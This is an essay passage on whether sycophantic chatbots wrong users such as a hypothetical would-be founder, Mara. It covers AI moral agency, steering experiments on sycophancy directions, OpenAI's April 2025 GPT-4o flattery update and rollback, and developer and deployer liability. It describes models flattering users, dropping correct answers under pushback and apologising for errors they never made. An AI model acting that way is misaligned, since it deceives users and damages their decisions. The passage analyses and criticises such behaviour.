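Semler discusses acting wrongly, not wronging someone, but the child seems to have done both. Her teacher will tell her to apologise to the boy she hit, and only he can forgive her. So it seems an entity must be a moral agent to wrong anybody, but need not be fully blameworthy. A model might then wrong Mara as a child could.

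Semler argues that teaching the child isn't the only reason adults call the punch wrong, because people say the same about children they will never meet and about adults whom no lesson would change. Lennie in *Of Mice and Men* kills without meaning to and partly knows that he has done something wrong. He has acted wrongly, even though his cognitive impairment means he isn't responsible for it.

Computer scientists use the word "agent" more loosely. One standard textbook applies it to programs that operate autonomously, perceive their surroundings, adapt to change and pursue goals. A company can therefore sell Mara an "AI agent" that is not an agent in Semler's sense and has no duties to her.

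### The case that current models owe nothing

Semler denies that existing language models act intentionally. One argument starts from a view that seems favourable to them, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's, that something has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it is a good way to explain and predict its behaviour. For example, a woman's desire to make guacamole explains why she buys avocados. Semler thinks that such explanations work badly for chatbots because their supposed beliefs keep changing. In Twenty Questions, a person picks an object and answers with it in mind, but a chatbot doesn't seem to pick one. If the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier answers equally well.

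Sycophancy adds to this evidence. Semler cites an experiment in which models often gave up correct answers to difficult questions after an invalid objection. If Mara's chatbot calls the plan excellent when she says she wrote it, but seriously flawed when she says a rival did, it is hard to say what the chatbot believes about the plan. Such indiscriminate flattery is some evidence that the chatbot has no opinion to hide.

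A follower of Dennett could answer that one stable desire, to please the user, explains all the shifts in the chatbot's behaviour. Semler replies that a goal isn't a desire. We can say that a plant grows towards the window because its goal is sunlight, but the plant doesn't want anything. An actor's behaviour also changes from film to film, but her interviews give us separate evidence of the person behind the roles, and we have no such evidence for a chatbot. Semler's reply is only partly convincing, because "It tries to please" does predict what the chatbot will do when Mara mentions that she wrote the plan, and Dennett's theory gives prediction a lot of weight. But the same theory might then credit the plant with a desire too, and a desire in that minimal sense would do little to show that the chatbot has duties.

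Semler's other main argument is that even if a chatbot acted for reasons, they would not be moral ones. A man who keeps a sexist joke to himself because the women in the room would stop talking to him has a reason not to tell it, but not a moral reason. Semler thinks preference training can give a chatbot only this kind of reason. It avoids sexist text because raters marked such text down, and it would produce the text if they had marked it up. Likewise, if the developer hired sterner raters and the retrained chatbot told Mara about the flaws in her plan, she would get better advice, but the chatbot would still be following the raters' preferences.

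Children also learn right and wrong partly from praise and scolding, so a history of rewards can't by itself rule out moral agency. Semler answers that children come to reflect on moral principles for themselves, whereas models trained in this way do not seem able to. Some of the evidence for this is out of date, because it comes from models of 2023 and 2024, which failed to multiply long numbers and struggled with two-step questions, such as who is the mother of the singer of "Superstition". Later models are far better at reasoning.

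Another part of the argument applies even when models reason well about morality. On a standard test of moral development, researchers put GPT-4 at about the level of graduate students. Semler points out that the model may have seen many examples of such reasoning in training, and that producing a moral reason is different from acting on it. Mara's chatbot could probably write a good essay on why advisers should be candid, and then call the next weak plan excellent. People don't always act on the moral reasons they give, but they often do, and Semler sees no comparable record for models.

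A different view grants that AI systems act but denies that they have duties. It comes from work on self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, which can harm people with considerable independence from their builders. According to this view, such a system can't recognise anyone's rights, weigh one right against another, or care about getting the decision right, so it has no duties. Its designers can still make it behave as though it had them. Similarly, a person shut in a room could answer every moral problem by looking it up in a rulebook, and her answers might be faultless without showing that she respects anybody. A deployer could likewise instruct its chatbot never to praise a weak plan, and the chatbot might obey perfectly without owing Mara anything.

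### Whether a model can care too little

The opposing case rests on Strawson's idea that blame responds to the quality of a person's will. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, compare two taxi drivers. Travis, a human driver, cares only about profit. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. Stopping would take time and nobody is watching, so Travis runs him over. Tesber, a self-driving taxi whose only goal is to maximise profit, detects a man in the same position, calculates that running him over is the most efficient option, and does so. They argue that if Travis's indifference is enough to make him blameworthy, it is hard to see why Tesber's isn't.

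Their argument has four premises. (An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake.)

1. An agent is blameworthy for its behaviour if the explanation is that it lacks an intrinsic desire for something right or good, or has one for something wrong or bad.
2. AI systems can have intrinsic desires.
3. Tesber has no intrinsic desire to avoid killing people.
4. The lack of that desire explains why Tesber ran the man over.

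"Blameworthy" here means only that it is fitting to see a bad quality, such as ruthlessness, in what the agent did and to disapprove. It does not mean that the agent deserves punishment or owes anyone an explanation.

The first premise simplifies a principle of Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder. Their principle concerns a *person* who has done a *wrong action*, while the premise covers any agent's behaviour, so it no longer requires the agent to be capable of acting wrongly. That is a large change, because Semler disputes whether an AI system can do a wrong action.

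To support the second premise, Altehenger and colleagues review the main theories of desire and argue that most of them allow AI systems to have desires. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory fits Mara's chatbot most closely. On this theory, to want something for its own sake is to have a learning system that tends to release a positive signal when it represents that thing. If Louis's dance partner smiles when he steps correctly, and the smile strengthens the habit that led to the step, then Louis wants people to smile at him. Similarly, a program that learns to play a computer game from a human player's feedback wants positive feedback. A chatbot that learned from raters' approval would seem to want approval.

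But most chatbots do not learn from a conversation as it happens. The reward model scored answers only before release, so Mara's delight at the word "excellent" strengthened nothing in the model she was talking to. On this theory, the system may have wanted approval during training, but the released chatbot has only the habits it acquired then. A defender could turn to the simpler theory that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. On that theory, the chatbot wants Mara's approval only if it represents her approval as an outcome and chooses its words to achieve it. It might just produce the kind of text that raters used to like, as someone brought up to say "please" may say it without hoping to gain anything.

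The third premise is true of Tesber by stipulation, but the same premise about a chatbot is doubtful. Sharma and colleagues found that raters reward truthfulness as well as agreement. If training on approval can make a chatbot want approval, training on truthful answers can presumably make it want to tell the truth. Its fault would then be more like that of a person who cares about honesty, but not enough to spoil a pleasant conversation. Altehenger and colleagues could accept this, since they say their claims about missing desires also apply to desires that are too weak.

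The fourth premise depends on when an absence can explain something. Crops can fail because the rains didn't come, but it would be odd to say they failed because aliens didn't bring eternal life to all creatures on Earth. Altehenger and colleagues say the difference is that the rains could easily have come. They use this distinction to avoid blaming dogs and toddlers. A dog could not easily have acquired a desire to avoid killing people, so the lack of that desire doesn't explain what it does, whereas a programmer could easily have given Tesber the desire.

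This makes Tesber blameworthy partly because somebody else could easily have built it differently, which seems a better reason to blame the programmer. Altehenger and colleagues reply to a related objection, that AI systems resemble people manipulated into having bad characters, by saying that Travis would be ruthless even if evil neuroscientists had made him so. That seems right about Travis, who understands what he is doing to the man in the lane, but it is still disputed whether Tesber understands anything of the kind.

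If all four premises hold for Mara's chatbot, it would be fair to call the chatbot obsequious and to disapprove of it, but Mara's neighbour could fairly do the same. To show that the chatbot had wronged her, Mara would also need to show that it owed her candour, and the argument has no premise about what an AI system owes to anyone.

### What happens inside a flattering model

Some of these questions depend on what a model represents when it flatters. When a person knows the truth and says the opposite, that usually suggests intention. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for something similar in open models, whose internal activity researchers can record and alter.

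The researchers used simple sums and facts, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the prompt was neutral. A user might say that she believes 18 − 12 is 5 and ask what the model thinks. If the model answers 5, that counts as sycophantic agreement, because it answered 6 when the prompt was neutral. If the user says 6 and the model agrees, that is genuine agreement. They also added praise, such as complimenting an insightful question, to some of the responses, whether or not the answers were correct.

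A language model processes text in layers, each of which turns the text so far into a long list of numbers. For each behaviour, the researchers averaged these numbers over examples that showed it and subtracted the average over examples that didn't. The result is a direction in the model's internal space. In the early layers of their main model, Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means nothing in common). By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, though it rose somewhat in later layers. Praise had a separate direction throughout.

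The researchers then added each direction to the model's activity while it was answering. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, and the rates of the other behaviours by at most about 1 point. They could also increase praise with little effect on the other behaviours, although in one smaller model this changed another behaviour by about 8 points.

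So when the model repeats a user's claim, its internal state differs depending on whether the claim is true. A model that says 5 may still carry information that distinguishes this answer from a correct one. This counts against the idea that a sycophantic model repeats claims without registering whether they are right. At least for simple facts, it also weakens Semler's suggestion that nothing stable underlies the model's shifting answers.

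That falls well short of an intention to deceive. Intending to deceive someone means saying something false in order to make her believe it. A company's accounts department may have the correct sales figure while its brochure gives a wrong one, but this doesn't show that anybody decided to mislead customers. Similarly, the experiment identifies internal activity that makes false agreement more likely, but it doesn't identify a purpose for the agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to deception.

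Because the model knew all the answers in these tests, it also agreed with false claims close to 0% of the time until the researchers intervened. On a harder set of questions about popular misconceptions, it went along with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its replies without any intervention. But the researchers hadn't checked that it knew the right answers to those questions, so some of those replies may have been mistakes rather than flattery. Steering still worked on these questions, though less selectively.

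If a single desire for approval produced both agreement and praise, one might expect increasing one to increase the other. It mostly didn't, which is modest evidence against such a desire. This isn't conclusive, because a human toady may have separate skills for agreeing and complimenting and use both to get promoted. Vennemeyer and colleagues also looked only for simple, linear structure, and they allow that the behaviours may share something more complicated.

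Mara's case is even further from these experiments because a business plan has no answer like 6 that the researchers could check under a neutral prompt. They also did not distinguish deserved praise from undeserved praise. So their results can't show whether the chatbot registered that her plan was weak when it called the plan excellent.

### Whether blaming a chatbot has a point

Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, argue that people might have good reason to blame AI systems even if the systems are not blameworthy. They start from the premise that blame has several valuable functions. If blame would still serve enough of these functions when aimed at some kind of entity, they argue, we have a reason to blame entities of that kind, though other reasons may outweigh it. They claim that blame would still serve enough of them when aimed at AI systems. They have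 in mind systems that are agents in a minimal sense, with something like beliefs and goals that guide what they do.

The first premise is hard to deny, although philosophers disagree about which functions of blame are valuable. Altehenger and Menges set aside retribution because they don't think it good in itself that guilty parties suffer, and they doubt that blame could make a present-day AI system suffer. They rely instead on functions such as changing behaviour, starting conversations about right and wrong, protesting, showing where one stands, and adjusting relationships.

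One objection to the second premise is that a useful response can still be unfitting. Blaming an innocent colleague may unite an office and show everyone's commitment to punctuality, but the blame is unfitting because she has done nothing wrong. Altehenger and Menges answer that blaming the innocent is normally objectionable because it hurts them, and an AI system isn't hurt. Blaming the system is therefore not unfair, but it can still be inaccurate. If the chatbot owed Mara nothing, she is wrong to tell her friends that it betrayed her, even though saying so injures nobody.

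How well the third premise holds up depends on the function. Blame could change an AI system's behaviour if engineers reprogrammed it in response, or if it learned directly from complaints. This would work badly for flattery, because people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic replies more highly than candid ones. A system that learned from its users' reactions would therefore receive little blame for flattery and a lot of approval.

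People can protest against someone who cannot understand the protest. They still condemn American slaveholders, who are long dead, and in doing so show one another what they won't accept. Mara's friends could condemn the chatbot's reply for the same reason. But the slaveholders were moral agents when they did what people condemn them for. The chatbot may never have been a moral agent, so the comparison doesn't show that protest makes sense without a wrongdoer.

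Altehenger and Menges imagine replacing a butler with an AI system that draws up the staff plan. The system starts neglecting the plan to hunt for bargains online, and its users stop relying on it. Altehenger and Menges count this as a form of blame, because the users are responding to a breach of the standards for their relationship with the system. Mara can stop asking the chatbot about her plans, but she would also stop using a thermometer that kept giving the wrong temperature, and nobody would say that she blamed the thermometer.

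Blaming the chatbot also risks letting the companies escape blame. Altehenger and Menges agree that this risk can outweigh the reason for blaming an AI system. But they add that sometimes nobody else will be to blame, and that sometimes the real culprit isn't there when a victim needs support. If a robot waiter serves white customers first, a bystander who immediately says that this is unacceptable shows solidarity with the people it made wait. Mara's case isn't urgent in this way, so her sister can show solidarity just as well by saying that the company should never have let the chatbot review business plans.

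People's anger at chatbots would not show that chatbots are blameworthy. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel described how viewers of a simple film saw intentions in moving geometric shapes. Semler mentions a triangle followed by a cluster of circles, which people naturally describe as a chase. People are far more likely to see intentions in a chatbot that replies in fluent English, and its designers may have encouraged them to. So even if most participants in an experiment blamed a chatbot for bad advice, this would be better evidence of how people respond to conversation than of what the chatbot owed anyone.

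### An apology from the chatbot

Suppose Mara goes back to the chatbot after her business fails and writes that she gave up her job because of its praise. It would very likely apologize and say it should have been more critical. When ChatGPT was new, Altehenger and Menges doubted that such systems could explain or justify their decisions, and thought it unclear whether they could ask for or receive forgiveness. Chatbots now readily produce explanations, but a plausible explanation may not describe what actually led to the earlier answer.

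The apology would also be poor evidence that the chatbot had recognised a mistake, since an assistant may admit to mistakes it hasn't made as soon as a user objects. If Mara's chatbot does that, it would have apologised even if its review had been candid and correct and she had complained that it was too harsh. She could check by making that complaint in a new conversation.

Strawson thought that asking for forgiveness means repudiating the attitude behind an injury, but the chatbot may have had no such attitude. It also can't reliably promise to do better. Unless the developer changes the model or the deployer changes its instructions, the chatbot will probably praise the next weak plan too, even if it has just apologised to Mara. It also has no money to compensate her for her loss.

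Such an exchange can still help her. The chatbot might finally list the flaws in the plan, which she could use if she starts again, and some people may feel better for reading a kind reply. It could also do harm if she feels the matter is closed and never complains to anyone who could compensate her or change the product. The apology would mean more if the deployer had looked into what happened, decided it was at fault, and used the chatbot to say so and offer her compensation. But then the apology would come from the deployer, and the chatbot would only be delivering it.

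## What developers and deployers are responsible for

The chatbot can't pay Mara back and probably owes her nothing, so she has to take her complaint to the companies that developed and deployed it. Different people may be responsible in different ways. One may have caused the flattery, another may have to explain it, and a third may owe her money.

### What "responsible" can mean

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts a scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Someone can be responsible for an outcome because she helped cause it, her role gave her duties concerning it, the law makes her liable for it, or she is morally responsible for it. The paper divides moral responsibility into two levels. An outcome is *attributable* to her if she caused it voluntarily and could reasonably have foreseen it, which makes it fair to ask for her reasons.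 She is *accountable* for it if she also fell short of a duty or of the care people expect from one another, and she deserves resentment or a demand for an apology only if she is accountable.

In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a report funded by OpenAI, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) follow the philosopher David Shoemaker in treating answerability as a separate level of responsibility. They discuss an adult who sends a child into a bank with a gun. If the child thinks it is a game, the robbery is still attributable to her in Shoemaker's sense, because she meant to do what she did. If she knows that the aim is to get money, she can give a reason for what she did, so she is answerable too. Only the adult understands why robbing people is wrong, so only the adult is accountable.

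In a company, these kinds of responsibility can fall on many more people. Suppose a rater's choices helped cause the praise Mara received. He followed his instructions, and the result doesn't reflect on him. A designer had added "be encouraging about people's projects" to the training criteria because he hates harsh bosses. The praise does reflect on him, since it expresses what he values, but he had good reason to expect colleagues to test the result. His manager cancelled the test to finish a day early, and she deserves the blame. By the time Mara complains, the manager has left, and her successor has to answer for the product, although he had no part in making it. A larger firm then buys the company, including its debts, and must pay any compensation.

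Many people can qualify as causes of the same outcome. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Suppose a model learns to flatter if at least 5,500 of 10,000 rating choices favour flattery, and 6,000 do. The model would still have learned to flatter without any one of those 6,000 choices. But each belongs to some group of exactly 5,500 that would have been too small without it. By this test, everyone who preferred a flattering answer helped cause Mara's review. Calling them causes is harmless as long as the word isn't an accusation. Porter and colleagues mention that NHS England advises investigators of patient harm to avoid the word because readers so strongly associate it with blame.

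Someone may have to answer for something, or repair it, without having caused it. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) gives the example of a ship's captain, who is responsible for everything that happens on board. *What's my role?* (2024) notes that someone can be vicariously responsible without having contributed to the outcome. Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of liability, which is hard to reconcile with their own example of employers who pay for what their employees did. Causation is much more plausible as a condition of blame.

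These schemes mostly concern what someone is responsible *for*. Mara's complaint also requires that somebody be responsible *to* her, which Porter and colleagues leave implicit. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) explains that the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI makes this relationship central. A developer may have to answer to its investors for the cost of a bad release and to Mara for the responses she got from it, and satisfying the investors does not meet its responsibility to her.

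### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of unintended flattery is an update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used at the time. Most of what outsiders know about the decisions behind it comes from two OpenAI posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published three days later. OpenAI admits error in both, which makes them more believable than advertising, but the company still chose what to admit.

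OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for example whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves. For the April update, staff combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user between conversations) and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each reply. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made the shift worse.

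Changing how signals are weighted can favour flattery even if nobody lowers the standard for candour. Suppose, in an invented example, that a candid answer beats a flattering one by 1 point on the main signal but loses by 2 points on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings 0.2, candour wins by 0.8 to 0.4. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, flattery wins by 0.8 to 0.6.

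In review, the updated model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, which cover mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Users in a small trial seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Experienced staff also chatted with the model, and some said it "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related issues, such as emotional reliance, but none of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy.

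Someone then had to decide whether a few testers' unease outweighed good figures. OpenAI released the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

| Stage | What OpenAI knew | What it did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it | How the separate changes would combine |
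| Review | Test scores were good, trial users were pleased, and some expert testers had doubts | How sycophantic the model was |
| Decision to release | The testers' doubts conflicted with the figures | What lay behind the doubts |
| Release, 24–25 April | Nothing further until users responded | How the model would behave with the public |
| Sunday 27 April | Two days of monitoring had made it clear that the behaviour was unacceptable | Which changes were to blame |
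| 2 May | The new reward signal and the other changes had probably acted together | How much each had contributed |

Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI says the model had flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, and that the company had intended none of this. An update like this could easily have encouraged someone like Mara to resign.

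### Foreseeability, control and cost

To decide whether a company was at fault, we can ask what it could have foreseen, what it could have done differently, and what it would have had to give up to do so. The first two questions correspond to the conditions of knowledge and control that Porter and colleagues set for moral responsibility. The third matters because a company could prevent almost any harm by releasing nothing.

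A company can be negligent about a risk it never noticed, so it would not be enough for OpenAI to say that it foresaw some sycophancy but not such a sudden increase. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers should test AI systems extensively before release because the behaviour of these systems is hard to predict. They are writing about systems that act on a user's behalf, such as an automated investor, but the argument applies equally well to sycophancy in chatbots, which researchers had measured two years earlier. OpenAI had also just added a reward signal based on users' approval, so it had a specific reason to check whether the model was now pleasing them too much.

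OpenAI clearly had control, since it could have kept running the old version, which it restored a few days later. Users would also have lost little by waiting, because the old version was good enough to go back to, whereas even a tiny risk to each of 500 million users adds up.

Measuring sycophancy was feasible too, since Sharma and colleagues had published workable tests well before the update. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a secondhand listing of benchmark results from after the update, gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 14.5, compared with 5.2 for the main version of GPT-5 and 4 for the version that reasons at length.

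All this supports a charge of negligence better than one of recklessness. Recklessness would require that someone at OpenAI recognised the update might be dangerously flattering and released it anyway, and unease about a model's tone doesn't amount to recognising that danger. The decision to release may also have been less faulty than the preparations for it. Whoever made it had good results and a vague feeling from a few colleagues, and many careful people would have trusted the results. The results were misleading because nobody had made a sycophancy test part of the release process. *What's my role?* lists "unassigned" among the ways a responsibility can fail, and that seems to describe what happened here. The company had people who studied sycophancy and people who approved releases, but apparently nobody was responsible for making sure that the researchers' findings reached the people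 approving releases.

OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. The promise shows that the company considered the burden of these measures acceptable, though it doesn't prove that the company had been negligent.

### What developers measured in 2026

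Developers now release most major models with a system card that reports how they tested the model. In the 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that sycophancy is "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, although "wet blanket" replies, which discourage the user, became slightly more common. That side effect is a downside of preventing flattery. If a developer trains its model to find fault with every plan, someone with a good plan may give it up, and she would have a complaint much like Mara's.

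Developers also test for related problems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results on user wellbeing broadly comparable to those of Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model encourages emotional reliance in users under 18, and reports an improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests of how closely OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, the company's published rules for their behaviour. A later version of the rules, quoted at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and says the model should consider how a user might respond to consequences she has overlooked. By that standard, Mara's chatbot should at least have mentioned the flaws in her plan, and a company that has published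 such a standard can hardly tell her that the product was never meant to be candid.

It's harder to say whether models have become less sycophantic overall. A Stanford team tracked known weaknesses of language models and found that nearly half had faded, on average 16 months after a paper first described them. Agreeing with users was one of three that had grown worse, according to Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (in English, "AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more"). This may be compatible with Anthropic's result, since one model can be less sycophantic than its predecessor while models in general become more so, and the two results may concern different behaviours.

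Mara would also need to know how often a model overpraises people in ordinary use. The Astra card says its tests for younger users draw on some of the most difficult conversations, so the scores don't estimate how often problems occur in typical use. Difficult tests are good for comparing models, but whether a risk was reasonable depends partly on how many people it affected. A developer could halve its model's failure rate on a hard test while the model still flattered thousands of people a day.

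### What users reward

A developer that reduces flattery may lose customers, since people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred the sycophantic replies. OpenAI found the same preference in its trial, where users liked the updated model, and relied on this when it decided to release the model.

The timing of feedback makes the problem worse. Mara reads the word "excellent" on Monday and presses thumbs-up. When her business fails the following spring, nobody asks her to rate Monday's reply again, so the company still has her recorded as a satisfied customer. OpenAI said after the rollback that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users discover the mistake and remember that the chatbot encouraged it, but not when they blame something else and still like the chatbot.

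Pressure from competitors whose AI flatters users is a weak excuse for a company to let its own AI do the same. That pressure does help explain the company's behaviour, and it is a reason for companies to adopt a common standard. But a garage that skips brake checks because the garage next door is cheaper still owes its customers the same care. Once a company knows that flattery improves its own figures, it should trust those figures less and look harder for flattery.

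### What the deployer decides

The deployer doesn't choose the reward signals or the raters, and it usually can't inspect them. But it makes several decisions that the developer can't make for it. OpenAI was both developer and deployer in April 2025, and its first step to reduce the flattery was to change the model's standing instructions, which a separate deployer could also have done. Instructions can also increase flattery. "Be supportive" may sound harmless to the person who writes it but make the model call more weak plans excellent.

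A deployer can increase flattery without telling the model to flatter. Suppose its staff try ten versions of the model's instructions each month and keep whichever brings users back most often. If flattered users return more, the staff will tend to keep the flattering versions, just as training tended to favour flattering answers. Nobody intends this at first, but the flattery becomes intended once the staff learn that it brings users back and keep a version for that reason.

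The deployer also knows more about its audience than the developer does. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to apply stricter limits, including limits on emotional reliance, when it knows or predicts that a user is under 18. A firm that sells a homework app to schools doesn't have to predict this. Adults can be vulnerable too, sometimes only for a few weeks. An app for people thinking of leaving their jobs will attract many who badly want to hear that they should. Its deployer owes its users more caution than the deployer of a pet-naming app does.

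Before relying on a model, a deployer should find out what the developer has learned about it. Clatterbuck and colleagues propose that developers publish track records for particular tasks, such as the percentage of flights that users of an automated travel assistant miss. The equivalent for Mara's app would be how often the model praises a weak plan when the user says she wrote it. An average over all tasks would be nearly useless, because the rate of overpraise varies so much with the subject. If the developer has no such figure, the deployer can produce a rough one, perhaps in an afternoon, by submitting fifty weak plans with and without the words "I wrote this".

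Such a test goes out of date when the developer changes the model. OpenAI didn't announce its April update in advance because it expected the update to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. If a model can change in this way, deployers need to repeat their tests when it does, and the developer needs to tell them about each change.

How much each party must do after release depends on who supervises the model. Clatterbuck and colleagues, following the philosopher Sven Nyholm, compare two crashes from 2016. They assume that the person in a Tesla had instructions to watch the road and take over if necessary, whereas Google's own staff monitored and updated its self-driving car. It could make sense to hold the Tesla's user accountable, but Google was at least partly responsible for its car. A developer that runs a model on its own computers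 is in Google's position, because it can see problems and withdraw the model. If a deployer downloads an open model and modifies it, the developer can no longer withdraw it, and most of the duty to monitor it passes to the deployer.

Companies may want to treat the user as the supervisor by telling her to check important answers. Porter and colleagues warn of the "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest to an accident absorbs blame that belongs to people further removed from it. They say a duty should be one its holder can practically carry out, and that expecting a driver to instantly take over an automated car fails this test. Mara can check an address, but she asked about her plan because she couldn't judge it herself. Telling her to check the answer gives her back the job she needed help with.

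### When the company is at fault and its staff are not

Porter and colleagues accept that institutions are moral agents, but they treat an institution's agency as ultimately reducible to that of the people in it. This comes close to saying that a company can be at fault only if somebody in it is at fault. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defend a stronger view of institutional agency in *Group Agency* (2011). They argue that an organisation can reach judgements that differ from those of most of its members, and that it can be responsible for acting on them in a way that no member is.

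Suppose Asha, Ben and Chloe review a model before release. Company policy is to delay the release if and only if the model overpraises users' work and this would lead some users into serious losses. Each reviewer considers both conditions, then votes on whether to delay.

| | Does the model overpraise? | Would this cause serious losses? | Delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
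| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Ben has seen recent tests in which the model overpraised, but the surveys he has read suggest that people take a chatbot's compliments lightly. Chloe has read letters from customers who staked their savings on the model's advice, but it did well in the tests she has seen. Each is reasonable given that evidence and votes consistently with the policy. The company releases the model by two votes to one, although a majority of its reviewers accept each ground for delay.

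The result depends on the voting procedure. If the company had voted on each ground and then applied its policy, it would have delayed the release, even though only Asha favoured that. If delay also required a third ground, such as an affordable fix, and each reviewer rejected a different ground, everybody would vote to release even though a majority accepted each ground.

Suppose one person believed that her model overpraised people, that this would ruin some of them, and that in such a case she ought to delay its release. She would plainly be at fault if she released it anyway. The company's minutes record the same judgements. Mara can complain that the company accepted every reason for protecting her and then failed to act on them. This complaint would be unfair to Ben and Chloe, because neither accepted both reasons, and to Asha, because she voted to delay.

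Often the fault will belong to whoever designed the procedure, or to a chairperson who should have made Ben and Chloe compare their evidence, and a company shouldn't be able to protect a careless manager by taking the blame itself. But sometimes none of these people is at fault. The procedure may have worked well for years on decisions with only one ground, and its designers may have retired. List and Pettit think that a group is fit to bear responsibility if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge its options using the relevant evidence, and controls which one it takes. A developer with a review board, test results and the power to hold back a release meets these conditions, whoever is on the board.

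Unlike the chatbot that apologised to Mara, the company can also find out what went wrong, change the procedure and compensate her. OpenAI's accounts of the April update use "we" throughout and don't name the people who made the decisions, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them was personally careless. Outsiders can still see that the company had the relevant information in several places and failed to put it together.

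### Three versions of Mara's case

In all three versions, the developer and the deployer are separate companies, Mara receives the same reply, and nobody wants the chatbot to praise weak plans.

| | Flattery unknown to science | Flattery known but untested | Flattery increased by the deployer's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who helped cause it | Developer, deployer, raters | Developer, deployer, raters | Developer, deployer, raters |
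| On whom it reflects badly | Nobody | Developer and deployer | Deployer |
| Who must answer to Mara | Deployer, with the developer's help | Developer and deployer | Deployer |
| Who is to blame | Nobody | Developer, and the deployer for its own omission | Deployer |
| Who owes repair | Perhaps nobody, unless someone promised a reliable review | Developer and deployer | Deployer |

In the first version, no researcher has yet suspected that training on approval leads models to flatter users, and the developer has tested for every problem anyone knows about. Mara can still ask what happened, and the companies should try to find out. Their ignorance excuses them for her review, but they lose that excuse once they understand her complaint. If they then do nothing and the chatbot flatters someone else a month later, that person has a complaint that Mara didn't have.

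The second version takes place in 2026. The developer knows from published research that models like its own overpraise people, but never tests for it. The deployer advertises the chatbot as a reviewer of business plans and assumes the developer has checked. The deployer had no way to inspect the training, but it could have run the test with fifty plans without that access, and a firm that sells reviews should find out whether they are any good.

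One company's fault doesn't reduce the other's. If two inspectors each skip the same bridge, both are fully negligent. Likewise, each company owes Mara a full apology. They can divide the compensation, though, because she shouldn't recover her savings twice. If she lost £30,000, the companies have to agree on shares that add up to £30,000, and the developer might reasonably pay more if it knew more about the risk.

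In the third version, the developer has tested the model and warned deployers that it overpraises more when they tell it to be supportive. Mara's deployer doesn't read the warning. Some customers have complained that the chatbot is cold, so an employee adds "Be supportive, and don't discourage people" to its instructions. She wants a kinder tone and never considers that the instruction might also change the chatbot's verdicts. The developer has done most of what anyone could ask of it, though it would be more to blame if it had put the warning only on page 200 of a system card.

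The deployer might say that Mara could have received the same praise without the instruction. Suppose the chatbot praises 10% of weak plans without the instruction and 40% with it. Then of every 40 people whose weak plans it praised, about 10 would have received the praise anyway, and nobody can tell whether Mara is one of those 10. Arguably, the deployer should pay each of the 40 people three-quarters of what they lost. But it owes each of them a full apology, because it took the same careless risk with all of them.

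## How law assigns liability without intent

If the companies refuse to compensate Mara, she can sue. Courts often order people to pay for harm they never meant to cause, so the companies' good intentions would not end her case. She could claim in negligence, under the rules on defective products, or under the rules against misleading consumers. None of these requires anyone to have intended the flattery, but a loss like hers is hard to recover under any of them.

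### Negligence

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, someone who sues for negligence usually has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant was less careful than a reasonable person in its position would have been, that this carelessness caused their loss, and that the loss is of a kind the law compensates. Helen Palsgraf's claim against the railway failed because the court found that the railway owed her no duty of care.

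Carelessness may be the easiest part for Mara to prove. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L
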